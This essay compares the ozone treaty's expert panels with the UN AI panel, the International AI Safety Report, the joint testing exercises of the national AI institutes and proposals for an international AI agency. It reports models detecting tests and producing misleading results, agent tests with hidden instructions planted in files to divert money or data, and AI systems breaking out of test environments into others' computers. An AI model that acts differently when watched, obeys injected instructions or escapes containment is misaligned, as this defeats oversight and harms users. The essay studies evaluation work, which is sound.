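Much of the 99.5% phase-out would have happened without the Fund, since rich countries paid for their own conversions and chemical companies wanted to sell substitutes. The Fund's contribution is clearer in individual recipient countries. Vietnam, which joined the treaty in 1994, has stopped using three groups of ozone-depleting chemicals, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the country is now reducing its use of HFCs and of a fourth ozone-depleting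 group, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). Vietnam still has few facilities for collecting and recycling old refrigerants, so some of the gas in its existing equipment may still leak.

### Checking whether countries comply

Under the ozone treaty, each government reports its own production and trade of controlled chemicals. No international body certifies that a country has stopped using one, but scientists can compare the reported totals with the amounts of gas in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

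KT Press reports that a similar gap has now appeared between declared emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, and estimates from the atmosphere. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three regional monitoring projects and brought in the World Meteorological Organization to help. EcoPortal reports that possible host countries worry about their legal responsibility and about control of the data.

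Every country's emissions mix in the atmosphere, where anyone with good instruments can measure them. But a developer can keep an AI model hidden, so an AI treaty based on national reports would need some other independent check, such as inspections or protection for employees who report violations.

### Experts with something to sell

An engineer at a refrigerant company may know better than anyone whether a substitute works. But her employer gains if the panel calls its new product feasible, and may also gain if the panel finds fault with a competitor's. The parties adopted a code of conduct for the experts in 1996 and revised its disclosure rules in 2006, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19*. The current rules date from 2012.

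Members must declare their interests every year and report any important change within 30 days. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, these interests include patents, shares, jobs, consultancy work, paid research and advice to a government on significant treaty matters. A member may keep an interest secret to protect commercial or government information, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. A strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict of interest.

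If a dispute can't be settled informally, three quarters of the other panel members can exclude a colleague from an area of work. On a panel of 20, 15 of the other 19 would have to agree. That threshold is hard to reach among people who work together for years, so the rule is better at protecting unpopular members than at removing compromised ones. The rules also allow milder measures, such as letting a member with a conflict of interest join a discussion without taking part in the decision.

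The public can read the declarations. Marta Pizano, a co-chair of the panel, discloses that she often consults for the agencies that carry out the treaty's projects, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Suely Carvalho, who co-chaired the group that estimated the Fund's needs for 2027 to 2029, used to direct the UN Development Programme's work on the treaty, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members*. The rules don't treat a past job as a conflict if it can no longer reasonably affect a member's judgement. The two declarations show how few people know this field well without having worked for someone who has a stake in it, but neither is evidence of bias.

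An AI panel with similar rules would struggle more. Many of the best testers work for frontier developers, own shares in them and have signed confidentiality agreements. If they had to leave whenever the panel discussed their employer's undisclosed work, few experts might remain for the most important topics. The panel could instead take written evidence from company staff and let independent members draft the findings, though those members would have less up-to-date knowledge.

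### The UN panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Like the ozone experts, it may inform policy but not prescribe it. It publishes a yearly report and shorter briefs, and presents its findings to a UN meeting of governments.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 members after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Some work in industry, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce.

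The panel's rules required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The panel warns that leading models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them and at producing misleading results. It describes evaluation methods as underdeveloped and the institutions for independent risk assessment as "embryonic". Most countries, including many rich ones, can't assess the most capable models themselves. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China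 has 15%.

The UN panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but the evidence may arrive too late to be useful. Negotiators of the ozone treaty faced the same problem and solved it by starting with modest limits and requiring regular reviews. The UN panel can draw attention to the dilemma, but no government has to revisit a rule when the panel publishes its next report.

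The panel's members alone controlled the text. According to a disclaimer, the report represents a broad consensus among them, but none has to endorse every point, and it doesn't express the views of the UN or any government. This independence helped them publish quickly, but governments that dislike a finding can truthfully say they never agreed to it.

In a United Nations statement (2026), Guterres praised the report as independent science available to every government and urged leaders to act on it together. The news agency IPS (2026) emphasised its warning that AI is advancing faster than governments can regulate it. In China, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) presented it as the first official assessment from a high-level mechanism for international cooperation. The co-chairs described it more modestly as a common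 baseline, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. These responses show interest in the report, but not yet any influence on policy. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the other assessment at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Bengio chairs it as well. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed a year later. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and the contributors work at universities, think tanks and testing organisations in many countries.

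The International AI Safety Report is narrower than the UN report. It covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, the risks they pose, and how well developers can test them and reduce those risks. It makes no policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

Governments can comment on drafts but can't change the text. For the first edition, about thirty countries, the EU and the UN named representatives to an expert advisory panel. These representatives could publish a dissent, but the chair had the final say. Ireland's representative published one, saying the interim report was too negative. The chair therefore has more freedom than the IPCC's scientists, who must agree every line of their key documents with governments.

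| | Ozone technology panel | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments nominate them and the parties appoint them | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The UK appointed the chair, and governments name the advisory panel |
| Who controls the text | The experts, by consensus | The panel's members | The chair |
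| What governments must do next | Review the treaty's limits and decide on requests for exemptions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Money for acting on the findings | $695 million for 2027 to 2029 | None | None |

### Carnegie's case for two reports

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) in August 2024, after a workshop it held with researchers from Oxford and before the UN panel existed. The paper argued that no single report could satisfy everyone. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to write, but their involvement makes a report slower to produce and vaguer. Many countries also care more about AI's benefits, or about being left behind, than about the dangers of frontier models. A report broad enough for all of them could say too little about those dangers.

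The paper therefore proposed two reports. Scientists and governments would write the first together at the UN over several years, and it would cover a wide range of risks and benefits. The IPCC was the main model, although its assessments take five to seven years. Independent scientists would write the second every year. It would cover only the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions.

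The yearly report would also need a permanent home. Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts on competence, independence, resistance to political disputes and global reach:

- The network of national AI institutes had the right expertise but few members, and China was not one of them.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had long experience of producing yearly technical reports, but it could hardly include China as an equal partner.
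- The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that represents scientific organisations, had more independence and wider reach, but depended largely on funding for individual projects.

The paper advised against a purely scientific panel at the UN. It warned that such a panel might pay too little attention to the risks of advanced AI and still not win governments' support, since they would have had no part in the writing. If the world could have only one report, though, a UN-led one would probably be the most practical, according to the paper.

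There are now two reports, but governments didn't divide the work between them as the paper suggested. The UN chose a panel of scientists who publish every year, which is close to the design the paper warned against. The International AI Safety Report continues, but none of the three proposed hosts has taken over its secretariat, which the British government still provides. No scientific report on AI has the line-by-line government approval that the paper recommended for the UN's report.

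The fears about a UN panel have proved partly right. Its first report covers topics from agriculture to child safety, which leaves less space for frontier models. But the report came out quickly, and it warns about catastrophic outcomes and the lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. The fear that the panel would lack political support seems better founded, because the UN explicitly declined to adopt the findings as its own.

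Bengio's role in both projects makes them easier to coordinate. Pouget and colleagues had suggested sharing experts for this reason. But a government that distrusts his judgement can dismiss both reports, and agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two separately led groups would be.

### The American objection

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly appointed the panel by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Associated Press. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. *TIME* reported that Bengio had confirmed that the United States declined to back the 2026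 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

American officials argue that an international bureaucracy would slow innovation and give other governments, some of them authoritarian, influence over a technology in which American companies lead. This is a serious argument against a body that can block a model's release, but a much weaker one against a panel that can only publish and whose members include two Americans. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres described the panel's job as closing gaps in knowledge and assessing AI's real effects.

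Critics of the panel could reply that advice may lead to control. The ozone treaty partly supports this, since its experts' findings have led to limits that bind even countries that voted against them. But those findings had legal consequences only because governments, including that of the United States, had already ratified a treaty that provided for them. The UN panel has no such treaty, and the United States could refuse to join one.

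The United States has no general objection to international technical bodies. It helps run the ozone fund, although it announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the IPCC. The ozone treaty has offered American companies markets for their substitutes and limits on foreign competitors that kept using older chemicals. An AI panel has so far offered American companies mostly scrutiny. American support might be easier to win for a body that helped companies sell abroad, for example by replacing different tests in each country with one shared set.

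Even without American support, the panel is useful to countries that can't test frontier models themselves. They can compare its findings with what developers tell them, and regulators in large markets can use the same evidence when they write rules. But American companies could make the panel's work much harder by refusing to share data.

### What either AI panel could transfer or certify

Either panel could pass on little more than the written part of the biological-weapon test. Both work mainly from existing research. Pouget and colleagues wrote that the first edition of the International AI Safety Report had no way to include secret or proprietary data. They suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect such data from companies and remove sensitive details. A report can explain how to design a trial with volunteers and which scoring methods have proved unreliable, but it can't supply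 the secret questions or a tester's tacit knowledge.

The panels are less equipped for certification, because neither tests models or examines laboratories. Their reports can still help those who do. If the scientists find that models behave differently when they detect a test, certifiers should check for this before they accept a low score. Two governments that distrust each other would also find it easier to adopt a method that both panels judged reliable in their reports than one that either government developed.

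To get results like those of the ozone treaty, governments would have to add a rule that the panel's advice would inform, and money for countries that can't comply alone. The money would probably be easier to find than enough people able to train testers. If training and employing a tester cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), five testers in each of 50 countries, or 250 in all, would cost $50 million a year. The parties to the ozone treaty have just agreed on about $232 million a year for their fund.

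The rule would be harder still to agree on. Ozone-depleting chemicals came from a fairly small number of factories, and by the late 1980s large producers such as DuPont expected to profit from the substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was often cheaper than refusing. A developer can't sell a safety test in place of its model, and a bad result may prevent a release. But governments could restrict sales of untested models in their own markets, which would give developers a comparable reason to take part.

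Governments could ask the UN panel precise technical questions without a treaty, as the ozone parties ask their panels, because its mandate already allows short briefs on particular subjects. They might ask which published versions of the biological-weapon test give the same result when different laboratories run them on the same model. The panel would have to rely on laboratories willing to do the experiment and publish the scores, but governments would learn from its answer which version of the test was reliable enough to put into a rule.

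## The network of national AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the government bodies that could run such an experiment. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run three joint tests and written shared guidance for evaluators, so the network is probably the most practical attempt so far to pass AI testing methods between governments.

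The members have signed no treaty, and the network can't bind them or any developer. It also has no right to see a model before release. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the British institute, which was coordinating the network at the time.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

Governments agreed to create the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Shortly before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they described it as a gathering of separate bodies and not yet a body in its own right.

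In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members dropped the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as a commitment to the science of measurement, which would build public trust and so help people adopt AI. The British and American institutes had removed "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The American institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

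The new focus is narrower. In 2024 Adan and colleagues expected the institutes to work on companies' safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident as well as on evaluations. Since the network changed its name, almost everything it has published has been about how to run tests. The Trump administration can support this more easily, because a shared test doesn't oblige American companies to hold a model back. That was probably part of the reason for the change, though the members didn't say so. The drawback is that a network devoted to measurement has less reason to discuss what should happen when a model does badly.

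### The first two joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, just before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so they didn't need the company's permission. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the scores.

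Singapore led the second exercise, which the members reported in June 2025. They tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who spoke each language checked them. Both the safeguards and the AI judge were less reliable in some languages than in others.

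### Testing AI agents in nine languages

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents equipped with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member except the United States, although Japan AISI, the Japanese institute, counts ten participating countries. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on cyberattacks. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a leader.

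The members divided the work on fraud and leaks as follows:

| Member | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran the main tests, wrote the grading guides and led the analysis |
| Kenya | Wrote ten new fraud tasks |
| France | Supplied tasks from an existing set, and tried another model and a simpler set of instructions for the AI judge |
| South Korea | Varied the models' settings and size, and checked Singapore's grades for English |
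| Australia and Japan | Checked Singapore's grades for English |
| All participating institutes | Graded between one and three languages each |

Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One was a larger model that its developer keeps closed, and the other was a smaller, downloadable model. The tools were simulated, so an agent that "sent" money or data did no real harm. There were three kinds of task:

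- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent has to read contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails.
- A user asks for something harmless that an agent could easily handle unsafely. For example, it might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet includes a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks what to do.

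According to human graders, the larger model passed an average of 46% of the tasks (about 33% to 57%, depending on the language) and the smaller one 23% (14% to 35%). The best results in the second exercise, which used conversations, had been around 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but agents seem harder to make safe than chatbots.

The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. An agent that couldn't use its tools might fail a harmless task without doing anything dangerous, and agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. A low score could therefore mean that a model acted unsafely or that it used its tools badly, and a certifier would have to distinguish the two.

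The Korean team tested the larger model at eleven settings for the randomness of its output, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference. It also compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones usually passed more often, but one did worse in the fraud tests than a smaller model from the same family. The team suspected that the AI judge had mislabelled some results, or that the larger model was better at completing harmful tasks.

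Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They examined how rewording the instructions affected the agents and looked at bugs in the virtual computers the agents worked on.

### Why results differed between institutes

With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The larger model's results varied by 24 points across languages, more than chance would normally produce. But different institutes translated the tasks and graded the results for different languages, so some of the variation may have come from the institutes rather than the model.

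Translating the tools caused many of the problems. A translator might change a name in the task but not in the tool's code, and the agent would fail to find what it needed. Most countries started from machine translations, and they could not test every translated tool before the exercise.

Graders also disagreed about what counted as harm. Some thought an agent could safely send a patient's details to a doctor, while others thought it should remove the patient's name first. When a case was unclear, some graders chose pass or fail anyway and others marked the task as impossible to assess. Three other institutes checked Singapore's grades for English. Checking several languages this way would have shown much more clearly how much the institutes' grading differed.

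The AI judges also made errors. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, a user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a harmful task, then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed it for starting, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

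The judges were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than humans in Mandarin. Suppose human graders pass an agent on 46 of 100 tasks, and a judge passes it on the same 46 and 20 more. The agent's score would rise from 46% to 66%, and nobody would notice unless people had graded the same tasks.

### What the members agree on

The members published their points of agreement in early 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus and five open questions. The US agency NIST also published a notice of the consensus areas, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States was still taking part.

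More detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is meant for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses. It builds on draft guidance from NIST, which houses the US institute. The two documents leave some important matters open:

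| Subject | Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide what a test should measure before running it | Whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm |
| Effort | Adjust the model's instructions and settings to suit the purpose, and record each change | What to cut when money or time is short |
| Reporting | Explain the method and the uncertainty so that others can repeat the test | What to keep secret, and how flexible report templates should be |
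| Products built on a model | Test the whole product as well as the model | How to do it |
| Models that recognise a test | Report it when a model mentions being tested | How to tell when a model has noticed but doesn't mention it |

The guidance is most specific about elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers usually try several ways of wording a question. If they report the best score from those trials, they may only have found the wording that suits those questions. The members therefore recommend dividing the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, testers might use four to become familiar with the model, use about 150 to improve their method, and keep the other 46 unseen until the final test.

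This is good practice, but it leaves few questions for scoring. If a model answers half of the 46 correctly, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The members say the proportions are only a starting point, and that testers with a very large set can use a smaller share to improve their method.

The guidance covers less of the biological-weapon test than its title might suggest. It would help someone run a ready-made set of questions with automatic grading, and it requires them to check an AI judge against human graders. But it leaves out how to write the questions, interpret the score and run a trial with volunteers, as well as red-teaming and most of the special problems of testing agents. These parts need the most skill and would matter most to a government deciding whether a model was dangerous.

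Individual institutes have suggested answers to some of the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of these answers. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold dangerous data and methods for defeating safeguards. France's would first ask which decision a test could change, then start with a cheap version to see whether a thorough one is worthwhile. Singapore's explains how to test a whole product in realistic conditions. The network has not adopted these views. Its members plan to work on agents next.

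### How much of the method they transferred

The written method and the software were easy to share. Evaluators anywhere can use Inspect, a British testing program, or Moonshot, the Singaporean one used in the third exercise. Both come with many public tests installed.

Judgement was harder to pass on, and the institutes mostly learned it by grading real cases and arguing about them. After the second exercise, they added another AI judge and stopped showing graders the judge's verdict alongside the task, because the verdict might influence them. The institutes only learned that these changes were needed by running the exercise, though written guidance could have recommended both.

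Singapore's central role made the results easier to compare, but it gave most other institutes little practice at running the main test, since their work was translating and grading. France and South Korea probably learned more because they ran their own variations. The exercise therefore gives little evidence that Kenya's institute, for example, could now repeat the whole test without help.

The members also avoided the most sensitive methods. They mostly adapted tasks from public tests, and none of the exercises on fraud, leaks or languages required secret questions about weapons. Adan and colleagues thought methods for testing national security risks might best be shared only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

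The United Kingdom and the United States have worked more closely with each other. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum that planned at least one joint test of a public model and raised the possibility of exchanging staff, according to IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This fits Ding's theory that rivals share complex methods only if their scientists have worked together, and suggests that allies may need such contact too.

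Countries may keep their test questions private, even from allies. In October 2026, Scale AI unveiled DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the American institute. It tests how models handle requests that could have harmless or dangerous uses. FedScoop reports that Scale kept the questions private, so another institute that wanted a comparable score would have to obtain them or ask the American institute to run the test.

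### Who should run the network

A network of ten institutes needs someone to arrange meetings, keep records and make sure that exercises happen. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website based on work by The Future Society, a non-profit, compares three kinds of secretariat:

| Secretariat | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates between members, as the G7 presidency does | No country dominates, and each host can contribute its own expertise | Priorities change and staff lose track of earlier work |
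| Stays in one country | Steady leadership and established staff | Other members may think the host favours its own interests |
| Sits inside an organisation such as the UN or OECD | Wider reach, legal protection and shared funding | Slow procedures and less attention to frontier models |

Adan and colleagues proposed that the countries with the most developed institutes, which they took to be the United Kingdom and the United States, hold permanent posts, and that one to three other members join them for limited terms. This would preserve experience without shutting out smaller members, but it would give the two strongest members a lasting advantage.

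They also suggested three tiers of membership. Core members, those with established institutes, would have full voting rights and access to everything the network shared. Associate members, whose work on AI safety was at an early stage, would join working groups and receive some of the shared material but have no vote. Observers could include companies, universities and international organisations that contributed to particular projects.

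The tiers were partly a way to include China. Its developers are close to the frontier, but the United States and its allies might refuse to share sensitive methods with the Chinese government. Chinese universities or individual researchers could instead join as associates or observers. Companies could also be observers, which would let the network use their knowledge without giving them a vote on how to test their own products. But a country might resent a lower tier and decide not to join.

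The network has kept a simpler structure, with the same ten members as in 2024, no published tiers and no independent secretariat. The United States chaired it first, and the British institute calls itself the coordinator "in 2026", which suggests that the role may move again. This arrangement most closely resembles a rotating secretariat. Companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, but they are not members, and neither is China.

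The current arrangement is cheap and lets willing members start a project without waiting for the others. Its weakness is that a single government supplies the coordinator. If that government changed its priorities or cut its institute's budget, the network would have no staff of its own to continue the work.

### Working with standards bodies

The network is not a formal standard-setter. Fort compares three groups in which national institutes could help to write standards, and judges each on how quickly it could adapt, how widely other countries would accept its work, and how much its members know:

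| Group | Speed | Acceptance | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly US allies | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those countries | Medium | Medium | High |
| ISO and the IEC's joint committee on AI | Low | High | Low |

The allies could move quickly because they are few and have similar values. Fort hopes other countries would copy the allies' standards, especially if the allies made them legally binding at home. But China and the established standards bodies might object, and most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff.

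Talks between the United States and China would bring together the two countries with the most advanced developers. American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies is the main obstacle. China might also hesitate to join a group made up mostly of American allies, so Fort suggests the two countries could negotiate alone.

The ISO and IEC committee is the easiest route to start with because it already exists. But an AI institute could only advise its country's standards body or have one of its staff nominated as an expert. Institutes could still help, because most national standards bodies know little about frontier models and may otherwise rely on companies.

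In practice, the members have come closest to the first option. They completed their guidance about seven months after the San Diego meeting, which is quick compared with ISO's usual pace. But they chose a fairly easy subject and did not try to set a threshold. Fort would let the allies submit their finished standards to the ISO and IEC committee later, which would be a sensible next step for guidance that the institutes have already tried out.

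### The American block on early access

National institutes usually see new models because companies agree to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the US institute access in August 2024, but the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The British institute also relies on voluntary access. In September 2026, the US government pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold that access.

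The first public sign came early that month, when Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had not had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

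On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

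American officials wanted time to protect US computer systems before foreign partners received models that could help attack them. One official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It is unclear when the policy began, or whether it explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. The policy could already have been in place when Britain tested GPT-6 Astra, because the US government may have reviewed that model first.

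The block ended soon after it became public. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to his lobbying. None of these reports describes a written agreement, and Narayan was cautious about how long access would last. "You have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," he told Bloomberg, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

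The US had a reasonable motive, since a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems is dangerous in the wrong hands and a government may want to fix its own systems first. But testing before release is useful only if the testers have enough time. If the US review had lasted until the day before a launch, the British could have done little more than read the results.

The United Kingdom has the best-funded institute of its kind and a close alliance with the United States, so other members have little reason to expect better treatment. *Safer together* warned in 2024 that institutes might come to rely on one another for important safety work and then stop cooperating after a political change. The EU is somewhat less exposed to this risk because its AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models sold in the EU. That power mainly helps with models already on the market, and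 an American company could respond to an unwelcome demand by launching elsewhere first.

### Why the network certifies nothing

The members have never tasked the network with certifying models. *Safer together* suggested that they could agree to recognize each other's evaluations. The 2026 guidance may eventually help with this, but two institutes could follow it faithfully and still choose different questions, amounts of effort and interpretations of the score.

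To certify that a model had passed the biological-weapon test, the network would need several things it lacks:

1. **A common test and pass mark.** Adan and colleagues thought the network should leave the acceptable level of risk to others, so governments would have to set the threshold.
2. **Proof that each institute is competent.** Institutes would have to watch one another at work, as Common Criteria members do. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes took a step towards this in 2026, when they agreed on how to score an agent and then built separate test environments.
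3. **Secure access to models.** Developers would have to provide each new version early enough for a proper test. A contract could require this, but the American block shows that the developer's government would have to agree as well.
4. **A way to hold secret questions.** The institutes would have to choose between a shared custodian and separate sets.
5. **Rules for the certificate itself.** Somebody would have to sign it, hear appeals, and withdraw it if the developer changed the model or the testers had made a mistake.
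6. **A customer.** A regulator or large buyer would have to demand the certificate, or developers would have little reason to risk failing.

Secure access would be the hardest to get, since most of the leading developers outside China are American and the other members have little to bargain with except their markets. Proof of competence would be the easiest, because the institutes could choose a downloadable model and a harmless test, and each could run the whole test without seeing the others' results. Singapore would have to let the other institutes do the work themselves, even those that would probably make mistakes the first time.

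## Proposals for an international AI agency with powers of its own

Researchers have designed international agencies with more authority than the network of national institutes. After several AI systems broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, presidents, prime ministers and scientists also began to ask for an international body. The political texts give much less detail than the researchers' designs about who would make which decisions. Governments wrote two of these texts, and neither the United States nor China has signed either one.

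### A standards organisation that might also monitor

Ho and colleagues think the standard-setting body they propose, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, might also have to monitor compliance, especially if states were tempted to undercut one another's rules. Monitoring could be as light as states reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or as intrusive as inspections of large data centres. Audits of national regulators, like ICAO's, fall in between. It would be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

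Ho and colleagues leave open how the organisation would be governed. Governments might run it alone or share control with companies and civil society groups. Its technical staff might adopt standards or only draft them, and Ho and colleagues don't specify who could overrule the staff. They say it is unclear which procedures would be both legitimate and effective. To get around slow standard-setting, they suggest that the organisation could work with expert bodies that move faster, and that a small group of leading or like-minded states could deal with urgent risks first. A small group decides more easily, but it may struggle to bring in other countries later.

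Someone would also have to decide which models the organisation covers. Billions of people already use AI, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available. Updating the coverage is more than a minor technical job, because whoever does it decides which companies have to follow the rules.

States might join to get access to advanced AI or computing power, or because members refused AI imports from countries without a certificate. Some might adopt the standards without joining. Many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, follow its standards because they think the standards serve their interests.

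### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea of import restrictions much further. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions based on whether their oversight of AI met international standards. National regulators would remain responsible for overseeing individual companies and projects.

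States would enforce the certificates by banning goods that have AI from uncertified countries in their supply chains. According to a review of such proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a state would have to enforce these restrictions to get its own certificate. Companies would also need a licence to train a model using more than a set amount of computing, and cloud providers could refuse to serve companies without one.

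The certifiers would decide whether a country passed, but their decision would penalise a country that failed only if other governments acted on it. A government could overrule them in practice by continuing to trade with an uncertified country, at the risk of losing its own certificate. The organisation would probably hesitate to revoke the certificate of one of its largest markets.

In an invented example, a country exports $2 billion worth of AI products a year, and proper oversight would cost it $300 million a year. If the states that enforce the ban buy 60% of those exports, the country could lose $1.2 billion and has a good reason to comply. If they buy only 10%, it could lose $200 million, and staying out is cheaper. The scheme therefore needs large markets to enforce the ban, and the two most useful would be the United States and China. Some evidence supports relying on trade. Steven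 Hoffman and colleagues, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them.

Customs officers would find the ban hard to apply. They could check which AI system a car contains, but they could hardly tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design its brakes. The certificate also covers a regulator, not its individual decisions, so a certified country could still approve a dangerous model, as the FAA approved the 737 MAX. The proposal does not cover military AI.

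### Institutes that could call for a pause

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which experts would judge individual models. It would apply to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, which is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Proposals for international agreements set this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴.

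Scholefield and colleagues would let national AI institutes set and revise the threshold. During training, the institutes or other public bodies would test each model above it, with access to some or all of the model's inner workings. The developer would have to convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much computing their customers used. An international institution might carry out inspections, which could make rival states less suspicious of one another.

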